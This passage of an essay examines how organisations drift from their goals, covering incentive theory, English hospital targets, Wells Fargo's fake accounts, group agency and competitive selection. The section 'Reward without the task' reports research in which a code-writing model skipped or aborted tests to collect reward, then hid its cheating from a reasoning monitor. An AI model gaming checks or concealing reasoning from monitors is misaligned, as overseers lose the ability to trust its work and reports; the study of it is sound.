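where *B*₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra hour of measured work. In the bicycle shop, with 5 hours on each task, another hour of either is worth 5 and she drops a full hour of checking for each extra hour of repairs. The best bonus is 5 − 5 × 1 = 0. If she dropped only half an hour, and the other values were the same, it would be 2.5. If repairing made checking easier, so that she did more of both, *d* would be negative and the owner should pay more than 5.

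In terms of the formula, the two sides in the dispute over teachers disagreed about the size of *d*. The formula also gives a reason not to distrust bonuses in general, because a measure that leaves out a lot of work does little harm if that work does not compete with the work it counts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom were explaining why so many employers pay a flat wage, not how organisations run out of control. In their account, an owner who understands his shop will choose to pay one. They pointed to American fast-food chains. A franchisee, who owns her restaurant, typically kept at least 90 per cent of its sales after royalties, while the manager of an identical restaurant owned by the chain usually received no bonus on sales or profits. The stronger incentive is safer for the franchisee because she also owns the restaurant and would lose money later if she neglected it. The pattern fits the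 theory, though it doesn't exclude other explanations. Employers can also split the job, paying one mechanic by the repair and another a flat wage to check.

So the proxy does lasting damage only if some other condition also holds. For example, the person who sets the bonus may not know what it displaces, or may answer to someone who looks only at the count. A new owner who has never repaired a bicycle and reads the monthly totals in another city would see that the shop had more than doubled its output.

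Rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the owner could find out whether the mechanic had spent one hour checking, and required it. The mechanic would then check for exactly one hour and repair for 11, and the value would be 11, which is better than nothing but less than half of what the owner had before. *Learning from Learning Machines* gives a general reason to expect this. A person or program that maximises something within explicit limits will often end up right at one of the limits. If a company could earn more without a law, the law is already holding it back, and companies that lobby for repeal presumably expect to earn more. A legislator who sets a limit slightly wrong should therefore expect to find companies operating exactly where it is wrong. Ending up at a limit is a theorem for some simple kinds of mathematical problem, but it is at most a tendency for companies,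 since many stay well inside the law to protect their reputation or because their managers have scruples.

### Targets in English hospitals

The largest trial of these ideas took place in the English National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the Department of Health gave hospitals, ambulance services and other health organisations a yearly rating of zero to three stars. It based the ratings on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most, and published the results. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs, and the regime became known as "targets and terror".

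The reported figures, collected in Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in accident and emergency departments spent more than four hours there. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3 per cent did. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some had managed only 40 per cent before the ratings began. By the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

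Bevan and Hood then looked for signs that managers had met the targets without serving their purpose. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In an accurate record, the number of calls falls gradually as response times increase, but some of these services had a sudden peak at eight minutes and hardly any calls just after it. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of entering. Others cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the measurement period. To meet a rule that emergency patients must be in a hospital bed within 12 hours, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

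A case at a large hospital closely matches the bicycle shop. The hospital had a target for how long new patients waited to see an eye specialist, but none for follow-up appointments for patients already in treatment. Doctors' hours were limited, so the hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. A parliamentary committee heard that at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. It is hard to believe that anyone in the clinic would have chosen this.

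It is unclear how common gaming was, because nobody audited the figures systematically. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found it in anything from 7 to 33 per cent of the organisations examined. They also give a counterexample, a London hospital that twice drew attention to its own failures in heart and lung transplants and stopped operating before the government could withdraw its status. They worry that such honesty may not last, because managers who report their failures will see colleagues who adjust the figures do better.

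Patients' accounts help to separate real improvement from adjusted figures. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 per cent of their emergency patients in under four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported being seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure was 77. The official figures were too good in both years, but the survey figure rose by eight points, so part of the gain was real unless the surveys differed in some important way.

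For planned operations the evidence is better, because Scotland provides a comparison. Its health service was run much like England's until 1999, when a new Scottish government took charge of it and did not adopt the English regime. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) measured how the share of patients with long waits changed in each country between 1997 and 2004, and subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. This method assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed alike, and the researchers found no sign of diverging trends before the split. The share of people on the list who had waited more than six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland. By the researchers' more cautious estimates, the regime cut the share waiting over six months by about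 a fifth and the share waiting over a year by about 60 per cent. The effect shrank when they allowed for differences in spending, staff or the population's health, but it did not disappear.

Gaming is a poor explanation for this result. One of the three data sets came from hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge anyone against the waiting targets, and it showed much the same result as the published figures. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), a later study by the same economists, Propper, Sutton and colleagues, looked for the damage that the multitask model predicts. It found that shorter waits had not worsened the kinds of care that were monitored less closely, and that patients were no less healthy when they left hospital.

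Scotland's gentler approach also produced misleading waiting-time figures. The published statistics left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had postponed their admission or whose cases doctors considered less urgent. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than a year, but figures that included the coded patients showed many who had. Propper and colleagues could not tell whether hospitals were using the codes to move people off the list. Even if they were not, the published figures could mislead the government although it had threatened nobody.

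The evidence from the health service therefore supports both sides. The eye clinic is a clear example of Campbell's law, and the ambulance figures are a good example of Goodhart's. But the waiting-time targets did what ministers and patients wanted on a large scale, and the best search for hidden harm found none on average. The difference probably lies in what each measure left out. The number of months spent waiting for an operation is very close to what patients mind about. A first appointment only begins the treatment of an eye disease, so a clinic has a reason to neglect the rest if its target stops counting there. However, an average over all of England can easily miss 25 people, so a good result for the country is compatible with a terrible one for those patients.

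### Decisions that belong to nobody

Bevan and Hood suspected that ministers did not look hard for gaming because they did not want to find it. They compared this with Soviet planning, in which the officials supervising factories depended on the same success figures as the factory directors and so tended to help them cheat. An organisation may have many people who could notice a bad result but no one whose job is to act on it.

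The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for them. Thompson proposed judging officials individually, by what they had contributed and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. They could not excuse their part by saying that someone else would have done it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because this punishes people for things they could not have known about. He also rejected blaming everyone collectively, because this treats the clerk who objected like the one who didn't, and in practice leads to nobody being held responsible.

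In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a British writer and former bank analyst, described a version of the problem that people build into organisations. He called it an accountability sink, an arrangement in which a person harmed by a decision can't reach anyone who could have decided otherwise. One of his examples is a passenger whose airline has cancelled her flight. She can complain only to the employee at the gate, who didn't make the policy and can't change it, and she never meets the managers who made it.

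He also tells of 440 squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right papers. Dutch government rules required the airline, KLM, to send the animals back or destroy them, and its staff put them through a shredder. After a public outcry, the airline apologised. The officials who wrote the rules had never imagined a shipment of live squirrels, and the staff handling the animals had no authority to make an exception.

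The steps are the same in both cases. One person writes a general rule, and another has to apply it to particular cases without being allowed to vary it. Complaints go to the second person, who can truthfully answer that the rule is not up to him. The person who wrote the rule never hears them and so has no reason to think that anything is wrong. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the organisation has lost the link between sensing and deciding, although it can still do both.

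Balchen's clerks were in a similar position, and their case shows why organisations set up such arrangements on purpose. If every official could make exceptions, applicants would gain by flattering or bribing officials. A nurse who has to refuse a patient a drug is also safer, and probably less troubled, when she can point to a rule. The harm comes when complaints have no second route to the people who write the rules.

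### The accounts at Wells Fargo

Both mechanisms were at work at the American bank Wells Fargo. Customers who use one bank for most of their needs are more profitable and less likely to leave, so for many years the bank's executives tracked how many products each household had, such as current accounts, credit cards and loans. They aimed for eight per household, under the slogan "eight is great". Branch employees had matching sales targets, and their pay and jobs depended on meeting them.

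Employees met the targets partly by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, described their methods in a September 2016 order. Some temporarily moved a customer's money into a new account so that the account would count as real. Others applied for credit cards in customers' names or signed them up for online banking with invented email addresses. The bank's own analysis identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorised. A wider review the following year raised the total to about 3.5 million accounts.

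The executives wanted customers who relied on the bank, but they got many accounts that nobody used, and the bank earned very little from these directly. According to the regulator's order, about 85,000 of the deposit accounts produced some $2 million in fees, and the cards added about $400,000. The first penalties totalled $185 million, and in 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

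A committee of the bank's independent directors investigated why this had gone on for so long, and reported in April 2017. Managers in the retail bank knew that the targets were too high. Some called them "50/50 plans", because they expected only half of the regions to reach them. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for breaking its sales rules, but it treated each case as that employee's fault. The personnel department had records of these cases but no system for combining them, and the lawyers handled each lawsuit separately. The board learned how many people the bank had dismissed only when the settlement of September 2016 made the figure public.

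A number as large as 5,300 was evidence that the targets were the problem, since a bank is unlikely to hire so many dishonest people by chance. The directors' account suggests that nobody in a position to draw that conclusion had seen the whole number. But the directors had an interest in telling the story that way, and later proceedings make it harder to believe that nobody could have acted. The regulator of national banks fined the former chief executive $17.5 million and banned him from the industry for life. The former head of the retail bank pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. The bank abolished the sales targets within weeks of the scandal becoming public, and someone could have done so earlier, as Thompson would have expected.

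It is more accurate, then, to say that nobody wanted the fake accounts for their own sake. Several powerful people did want the totals to keep rising, and the bank had been telling investors how successfully it sold several products to each household. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, sees this as a general weakness of corporations. Executives and directors are supposed to restrain the company, but they receive shares and options, so they profit from the same number the company is trying to raise. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives examples from oil, drug and food companies but no systematic comparison, and many well-paid executives have never presided over a fraud. Still, his point adds a motive that the bicycle shop example lacked. The absent owner might be persuaded to visit and see what had happened to the checking, but an owner about to sell the shop at a price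 that depends on the monthly total has a reason to stay away.

### Reward without the task

AI developers encounter an unusually pure form of the first mechanism. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the program to make whatever scored well more likely. Training can respond only to the score, so if the program happens on a way to score well without doing the task, training will strengthen that behaviour just as it would strengthen good work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

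In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, describe training a large language model to write software by rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. The model found two general tricks. It could end the program early, before all the tests had run, in a way that the grader counted as success, or it could trigger a command that made the testing software skip the tests. Both earned the reward whatever the quality of the code, and during training they spread from a few problems to many.

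As in the bicycle shop, effort moved towards the measured task, which here was passing tests rather than writing good code. But the mechanic gave 10 hours freely because she liked the work, and it took a bonus to draw her away from checking. A model starts this stage of training with only the habits left by its earlier training. It has no pension to protect and no colleagues who might object, so Merton's explanation has no obvious counterpart. However, it can make far more attempts than any clerk, which gives it more chances to find a loophole.

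The researchers also tried to supervise the model. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and this one often wrote plainly that it was going to get round the tests. A second language model that monitored the reasoning caught 95 per cent of these cases, while one that saw only the actions caught 60 per cent. The researchers then made a clean report from the monitor part of the model's reward. With a little of this training the model behaved somewhat better. With more, it went back to cheating in most of its attempts but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer noticed. As in the hospitals, the measure stopped being a good guide once it became a target. Baker and colleagues advised developers against training a model's reasoning to look harmless, even though this means tolerating some visible misbehaviour.

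## Can an organisation have goals of its own?

People say that a company wants to enter a market or that a ministry fears a scandal. The English philosopher Anthony Quinton thought such sentences were shorthand for claims about individuals. He wrote in the 1970s that to say the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. On this view, Wells Fargo wanted more accounts only in the sense that enough of its executives did, and a regulator could change the bank's aims by replacing its executives. But if a bank can have an aim that none of its people holds, new executives might serve the same aim as the old ones.

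### A decision that everyone opposes

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations have beliefs and aims of their own. Their case rests on a puzzle about voting, which Pettit had illustrated in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). In his example, Ann, Bob and Cath own the firm they work for and must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electric shocks. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and each of them could bear the loss of pay.

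| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bob | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cath | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three owners oppose the sacrifice, each for a different reason. If they vote on it directly, it fails three to none. But if the chair takes a vote on each condition and then draws the conclusion, every condition passes two to one and the firm has to buy the protection. Pettit points out that the chair could then announce the firm's intention to give up the rise even though nobody in the room intends it.

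Legal scholars had already noticed the puzzle in courts. Suppose a defendant has to pay only if he caused the harm and also owed the victim a duty of care. Two of three judges may find that he caused it, and two that he owed the duty, while only one finds both. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the verdict, but loses if they vote on each point separately.

Pettit argues that the owners, like the members of any organisation, can't keep voting on conclusions every time, because their decisions pile up. Suppose the members of a political party vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they vote on other spending. A majority may want to increase that too, even if each member's own views are consistent. Opinion polls often find this combination among the public, and nobody holds the public accountable for it, but a party that campaigned on it would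 be ridiculed. To be credible, the party has to let earlier decisions settle some later ones, even when most members would now vote the other way.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting rule will sometimes give contradictory answers or no answer to logically connected questions if it accepts whatever consistent opinions the members hold, gives everyone equal weight, and decides each question in the same way and only by the votes on that question. A group can avoid contradictions by requiring larger majorities, but Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency* that with four connected questions this would take more than three quarters of the votes. A firm with three owners would then need unanimity and would often be unable to decide.

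### What an agent needs

List and Pettit require an agent to have representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the capacity to act on both, so a strange vote does not by itself make a firm an agent. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they treat these conditions as sufficient as well as necessary, which means an agent does not need anything else, such as a body.

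The imaginary parking office whose clerks follow their founders' sales manual seems to qualify as an agent. Its register shows who has not renewed, its manual sets the aim of selling permits, and its clerks send reminders accordingly. But it would be a very limited agent. Pettit describes organisations as persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic" kind, which cannot see or remember anything except through their members.

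List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that if social scientists cannot explain what an organisation does without attributing aims to it, they have a provisional reason to think that it has aims. Physicists accept gravity for a similar reason, because they cannot explain certain events without it. Economists, for example, treat firms as maximisers of profit, and scholars of the Cold War often treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. Workers on strike do not form an agent on this account, because their individual aims are enough to explain what they do.

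It is hard to tell, though, whether an explanation is indispensable or only convenient. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but left the launch sites without camouflage, so American spy planes photographed them. A single agent who wanted secrecy would hardly have done both. The American political scientist Graham Allison attributed this to the routines of separate organisations. The crews who built the sites followed their standard design from home, where they had not needed to hide anything. The Cold War is one of List's examples, but treating a state as one agent was misleading in this episode.

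List applies the same three conditions to AI systems. The conditions do not specify what an agent is made of, so he suggests that group agents are AI systems with people as their hardware. He also notes that a company cannot act unless some of its members do, while an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. Pettit thinks that a person who acts for an organisation still decides whether to do what it requires or follow her own priorities. If Pettit is right, whatever a company does through its staff depends on people who could refuse, which is not true of software that acts alone.

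List thinks that an agent can deserve blame only if it can judge right and wrong, know the relevant facts and control its choices. A dog has beliefs and aims but does not meet this standard. List thinks that some companies meet it, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments that can consider a moral objection and act on it.

The question matters in practice when blaming individuals does not fully account for a harm. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain could not see them from the bridge, and the company's procedure let him assume that all was well unless told otherwise. An inquiry found sloppiness from top to bottom of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution failed because English law required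 a senior individual to be personally guilty. In 2007 Parliament created an offence based on how a company's senior managers organise its work.

List goes further. He would let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if their procedures make them fit to bear responsibility. He would apply a similar condition to AI systems, unless somebody else accepts full responsibility for what the system does.

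### The case for counting only people

An individualist can accept Pettit's voting example and still deny that the firm is an agent. Pettit himself concedes that nothing mysterious happens. Once we know what each owner thinks and which procedure they accept, we know what the firm will decide. The owners chose the conditions, the chair counted the hands, and one of them will sign the order for the equipment, which leaves nothing for the firm itself to cause. The procedure also binds the owners only as long as they let it. If all three dislike a result, they can vote again.

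The owners may not even need a second vote. Moen points out that people who know the procedure will vote with the result in mind. In Pettit's example, Ann believes that the danger is serious, but she wants her pay rise. If she alone votes falsely and says that the danger is not serious, that condition fails by two votes to one and the firm rejects the sacrifice, which is the result all three owners wanted.

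Moen's own example is a university committee that has to decide whether a young academic is good enough at both research and teaching to get a permanent post. He compares three procedures for resolving a contradiction in the votes, and finds that the outcome depends on what the members want and not on which procedure they use. If they care most about whether she gets the post, the committee turns her down under all three. If they care most about having the committee endorse their views of her research and teaching, she gets it under all three.

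Voting of this kind can also make an organisation look irrational. Moen imagines a party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against the scientific claim to deny the policy support. The party officially rejects a claim that every member believes. This is puzzling if the party is treated as an agent that forms beliefs from evidence, but what the two members wanted explains it.

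List and Pettit hope that members will vote honestly if their colleagues approve of honesty. Moen doubts it, because a majority who have just got the result they wanted have little reason to disapprove of how they got it.

His argument is convincing for a small committee, but it assumes that members know roughly how the others will vote and can see which decision their answers will affect. In a large company, the safety department might classify a danger as serious in spring, and engineers might approve a device in summer. In autumn, a finance director might discover that company policy now requires her to buy it. The engineers could not have voted strategically on a purchase they did not know was coming, and some may have left by then.

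An individualist will reply that these are still only people acting on poor information. That seems true, but the finance director has the same problem on either theory. She needs to know whether anyone can reopen the earlier decisions, and what that would take.

### Organisations without settled aims

Unlike Pettit's party, many organisations don't take trouble to keep their decisions consistent. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organised anarchies, in which preferences conflict, members do not understand how the organisation's own methods work, and people drift in and out of decisions. Solutions may come before problems in these organisations, whereas the usual picture is that an organisation notices a problem, looks for solutions and picks the best. The paper describes a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question", since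 somebody is selling it whether or not the payroll office needs one.

Each occasion for a decision is like a bin into which people throw whatever they have with them. Suppose a university has to appoint a head librarian. One professor comes to the meeting to complain about parking, and another wants to promote a piece of cataloguing software. The professor who knows most about libraries is teaching that afternoon and can't attend. The university may end up with new software and a librarian who can run it, although nobody thought the catalogue was a problem before the meeting.

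Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten decisions and twenty problems. A decision with no problems attached takes no effort, and each problem attached to it adds to the effort required. The decision happens as soon as people have put in enough. In every period, people and problems move to whichever available decision looks closest to completion. In the version with the heaviest workload, each problem takes 3.3 units of effort, so a decision with two problems attached takes 6.6. If people have put in 4 units when one of the problems moves elsewhere, the requirement falls to 3.3 and the decision goes through immediately, though nobody has solved the problem that left.

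The simulation shows that an organisation could keep making decisions without any aim that explains them, but not how often this happens. Cohen and colleagues relied heavily on seven studies of universities and claimed only to describe part of what almost any organisation does, part of the time. A university can be an anarchy when it chooses a librarian and still pay its staff correctly every month. Agency in List and Pettit's sense may therefore vary between departments of the same organisation.

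An organisation without settled aims can still be hard to control. A new vice-chancellor may win agreement to smaller classes, then find that different people attend the next meeting and the money has been promised to something else. Most of the others will lose interest, though, which gives her an advantage. In a 1974 book on American college presidents, Cohen and March advised anyone who wanted to change a university to spend time on it and persist.

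### Judging purpose by results

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to companies and governments, thought people paid too much attention to what organisations were meant to do. His rule was that the purpose of a system is what it does. In a 2001 speech, which *POSIWID* quotes, he called this a "bald fact" and a better starting point than anyone's good intentions. By this rule, the purpose of the sales system at Wells Fargo was to open accounts, whatever the bank said about serving its customers.

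Taken literally, the rule turns every side effect into a purpose. Wikipedia's *The purpose of a system is what it does* recounts Beer's joking conclusion that the railway existed to discourage him from travelling by train. He had a point, since passengers who have made the same complaint for years may reasonably doubt that the railway puts their comfort first. But it would be absurd to say that the railway exists partly to wake people who live beside the line, or that the English eye clinic existed partly to blind its patients because patients went blind while it met its waiting-time target.

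Beer also made a more modest claim, that there is no point in saying a system's purpose is something it "constantly fails to do". This is easier to defend. If for decades most people released from a prison have committed further crimes, we can doubt that the prison exists to reform them. We still don't know whether it exists to punish them, keep them off the streets or provide local jobs, because it does all of these.

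An article in Quality Digest defends a milder reading, in which the observer assigns the purpose. This avoids the absurdity, but the rule then shows only how an observer has chosen to describe an organisation, not whether the organisation has goals of its own.

We can tell an organisation's goals from its side effects by asking whether it would look for another way to produce an effect if somebody blocked it. If an inspector had stopped the eye clinic from delaying follow-ups, its managers would probably have looked for another way to meet their target, as managers at other hospitals did with theirs. If a cheap treatment had saved the patients' sight despite the delays, nobody would have looked for another way to cause blindness. So short waits for a first appointment were a goal, and the blindness was a side effect. Like Beer's rule, this test does not rely on what managers say about their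 intentions.

Passing even this test does not prove that something is an agent. When the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, smugglers and illegal distillers soon replaced the breweries as suppliers. The trade continued despite the ban, although no one directed it as a whole. Smugglers wanted money and customers wanted a drink, and between them they kept it going until the country repealed the ban in 1933.

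### How much agency the worry requires

People can depend on something, and fail to correct it, whether or not it is an agent. The alcohol trade escaped the control of a powerful government without having any beliefs or aims of its own. A town has also lost control of its perpetual parking permits if it cannot afford to buy them back. Most of the reasons to worry about institutions therefore hold even if the individualists are right that organisations have no goals of their own.

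An organisation resists correction on purpose only if it detects that somebody is trying to correct it, has an aim that the correction threatens, and for that reason does something it would not otherwise have done. Suppose a council votes to close its parking office, but the clerks keep posting reminders until they are locked out. The office has not resisted on purpose, because nothing in its manual or register concerns the council. It would be different if the manual required the clerks to brief a friendly newspaper whenever a councillor mentioned closure.

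One would then have to show that the resistance came from the organisation and not just from its staff. The former head of Wells Fargo's retail bank, who admitted obstructing a bank examination, had her own position to protect, so saying that the bank resisted too adds little. Better evidence would be a company that appeals against every adverse ruling because its policy requires it, although its lawyers and executives would each prefer to settle. Pettit's firm similarly bought equipment that none of its owners wanted to buy. The remedy would also differ, since replacing the executives would achieve little if their successors inherited the policy.

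People who think companies have aims disagree about whether reasoning with a company is useful. In *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them*, the blogger nablatheta argues that critics waste their effort when they appeal to a company's conscience as they would to a person's, and that they have to change its incentives instead, for instance through a law or by taking their custom elsewhere. List expects more from argument, because he thinks a well-organised company can respond to moral reasons. But this helps only if the reasons reach somebody with the power to act on them. At Schiphol, an argument for sparing the squirrels would not have reached such a person.

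## Does competition favour institutions that escape control?

Companies that are hard to correct can become common without anyone planning it, if they win customers from companies that are easier to correct. In this process, called selection, a trait spreads because organisations that have it survive or grow more than those that lack it. Selection could make a harmful practice common even if no manager wants it and no organisation has aims of its own. Replacing the managers might not end the practice, because the new ones would face the same rivals. How far a trait spreads depends on how much it helps an organisation grow and how reliably it passes from one organisation to another.

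### Survivors without a plan

The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An onlooker might praise their foresight, although they were just lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers on that road will get through instead, even though nobody has changed course.

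Alchian thought firms were in much the same position. Nobody knows enough about the future to maximise profit, but a firm that makes a profit stays open and one that keeps making losses closes, whatever its owners intended. A firm only has to do better than its rivals, which may all be making little effort.

Researchers can therefore miss the effects of competition if they only ask people what they decided. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells an interviewer that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that use less labour now have a cost advantage and survive more often, so the average firm still comes to use less labour. Similarly, evasion of the law could spread through an industry even if an investigator found that nobody in it had decided to start evading.

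Alchian also warned that survival can be due to luck. In his example, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs are still playing. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many others started.

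Sidney Winter, another American economist, objected that Alchian had not explained how a successful firm keeps doing whatever made it successful. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) attributed this to routines, the settled ways in which a firm hires, sets prices or decides what to research. Routines persist as staff come and go, and a firm looks for new ones mostly when its profits disappoint. Since profitable firms expand, their routines come to govern a larger share of the industry.

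In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that the organisations that survive in an industry tend to be those that resist change, a trait that matters directly for control. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that produce the same result every time and can account for how they did it. An organisation can do this only if it reproduces its own structure from day to day, which makes the structure hard to change. In *The evolution of inertia* (2004), Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll derived a theorem that median inertia rises over time in a population that no new organisation enters. The selection pressure is greater when a change in one unit forces changes in many others, and when the organisation's members cannot see those connections.

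A theorem shows only what follows from its assumptions, but there is some evidence that change is dangerous for organizations. In *Resetting the Clock*, Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) followed about a thousand Finnish newspapers from 1771 to 1963. Newspapers that made a major change were more likely to close soon afterwards, especially if they were old, but the added risk faded with time.

Inertia of this kind makes an organisation hard to redesign, even for its own directors, but it doesn't make the organisation disobedient. A railway with rigid signalling rules, for example, is slow to reform, and that slowness benefits its passengers.

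### Who chooses and who is harmed

*Meditations on Moloch*, a blog post by Alexander (2014), is the best-known statement of the pessimistic version of the argument. Its title refers to a god who devours people's lives in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In one example, rats reach an empty island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to search for food leave more descendants, until no rat makes art and the survivors are no further ahead of one another than before. Alexander thought that under intense enough competition, people will lose anything they value that a competitor can trade for an advantage. The Staffordshire potters faced this problem because they could not afford to stop employing children unless their rivals stopped too.

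Some of Alexander's cases do not depend on selection. He describes a country where everyone must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody hates the rules but obeys them, because each person expects the others to enforce them. No group is outgrowing another, so the citizens could free themselves once they trusted one another to stop together. The potters needed more than trust, because any firm that broke an agreement would have gained customers.

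Alexander also listed what holds the process back: spare resources, physical limits, enforceable agreements, and the fact that competitors often win by giving people what they want. A coffee grower who lets quality fall too far will lose his customers. But if a pesticide raises his harvest and makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowing why, competition will push him to use it.

Two studies show that the effect of competition depends on what customers want. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet the legal limits on exhaust fumes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015)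 found the opposite effect in English hospitals. An additional rival hospital nearby improved management and raised the survival rate after heart attacks by nearly 10 per cent.

Competition favours escape from control mainly when the control protects someone other than the customer. Heart attack patients and the doctors who refer them to a hospital both want the patient to survive. But a driver choosing a garage wants his car to pass its emissions test, while other people breathe the fumes. Controls often exist to protect third parties, so garages are probably a better guide than hospitals to how firms respond to regulation.

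Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. Alchian's argument partly supports this, because a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the most it could make. The owner of a busy garage that tests emissions can fail cars that pollute too much, earn a little less and stay open. If five other garages open on the same street, he may have to pass those cars to stay in business.

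### The arithmetic of selection

George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that shows how fast selection changes a population. In words, the change in the average level of a trait depends on how closely the trait goes with growth, plus whatever the population gains or loses when the trait passes from one round to the next. In symbols,

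*w̄* × Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*).

For a trait that a firm either has or lacks, *z* is 1 for business done by firms with the trait and 0 for all other business, so its average, *z̄*, is the share of all business done by firms with the trait. A firm grows by a factor of *w* in one round, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Cov is the covariance, the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of *w̄* and *z̄*. E is the average over all business, and Δ is a change.

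Suppose that ruthless firms hold half the business in an industry and grow by a factor of 1.2 in each round, while the others stay the same size, a factor of 1.0. The average growth factor is 1.1. The average of *w* × *z* is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the ruthless firms stay just as ruthless, the last term is zero, and their share of the business rises by 0.05 ÷ 1.1, from 50 to 54.5 per cent. After ten rounds it would be 86 per cent.

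Now suppose that a tenth of the ruthless firms' business loses the trait in each round, perhaps because new managers drop the practice. The last term becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06. This outweighs the 0.05 from growth, so the ruthless share of the industry falls by 0.01 ÷ 1.1, from 50 to 49.1 per cent, even though ruthless firms still grow faster than the others.

If the same rates continue, the ruthless firms' share settles at 40 per cent, where their faster growth exactly replaces what they lose. Poor copying can therefore limit ruthlessness without eliminating it, even when ruthlessness is profitable. The trait would die out only if a sixth or more of it were lost in each round.

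Price's equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever made the firms grow. It would give the same result if the ruthless firms grew because they happened to be in a booming city. To show that ruthlessness itself helps firms grow, researchers need a comparison like the one between garages with many rivals and garages with few.

### How well companies copy themselves

The American AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used Price's equation to argue that companies hardly evolve. They compete, sometimes die, and occasionally reproduce by spinning off a division. But much of a company's character comes from its leading officers, and a spin-off cannot inherit a copy of the chief executive. A spin-off may still resemble its parent, but if the resemblance fades after four generations, selection that happened earlier than that no longer has any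 effect.

DNA copies itself far more precisely than companies do. Yudkowsky put its error rate at about one in a hundred million per chemical letter per generation. In his example, a gene that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and it lasts long enough for other genes that depend on it to follow. He thought companies had been through ten generations at most, which would be too few even if they copied themselves as precisely as DNA.

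He granted that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but stars are sorted in a similar way. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be in the sky now, yet nobody expects stars to have evolved machinery to keep them burning, because long-lived stars do not pass on their features. Describing a complex feature of a company would take the answers to hundreds of yes-or-no questions. Knowing whether the company went bankrupt answers only a few of them, so human designers must have supplied the rest.

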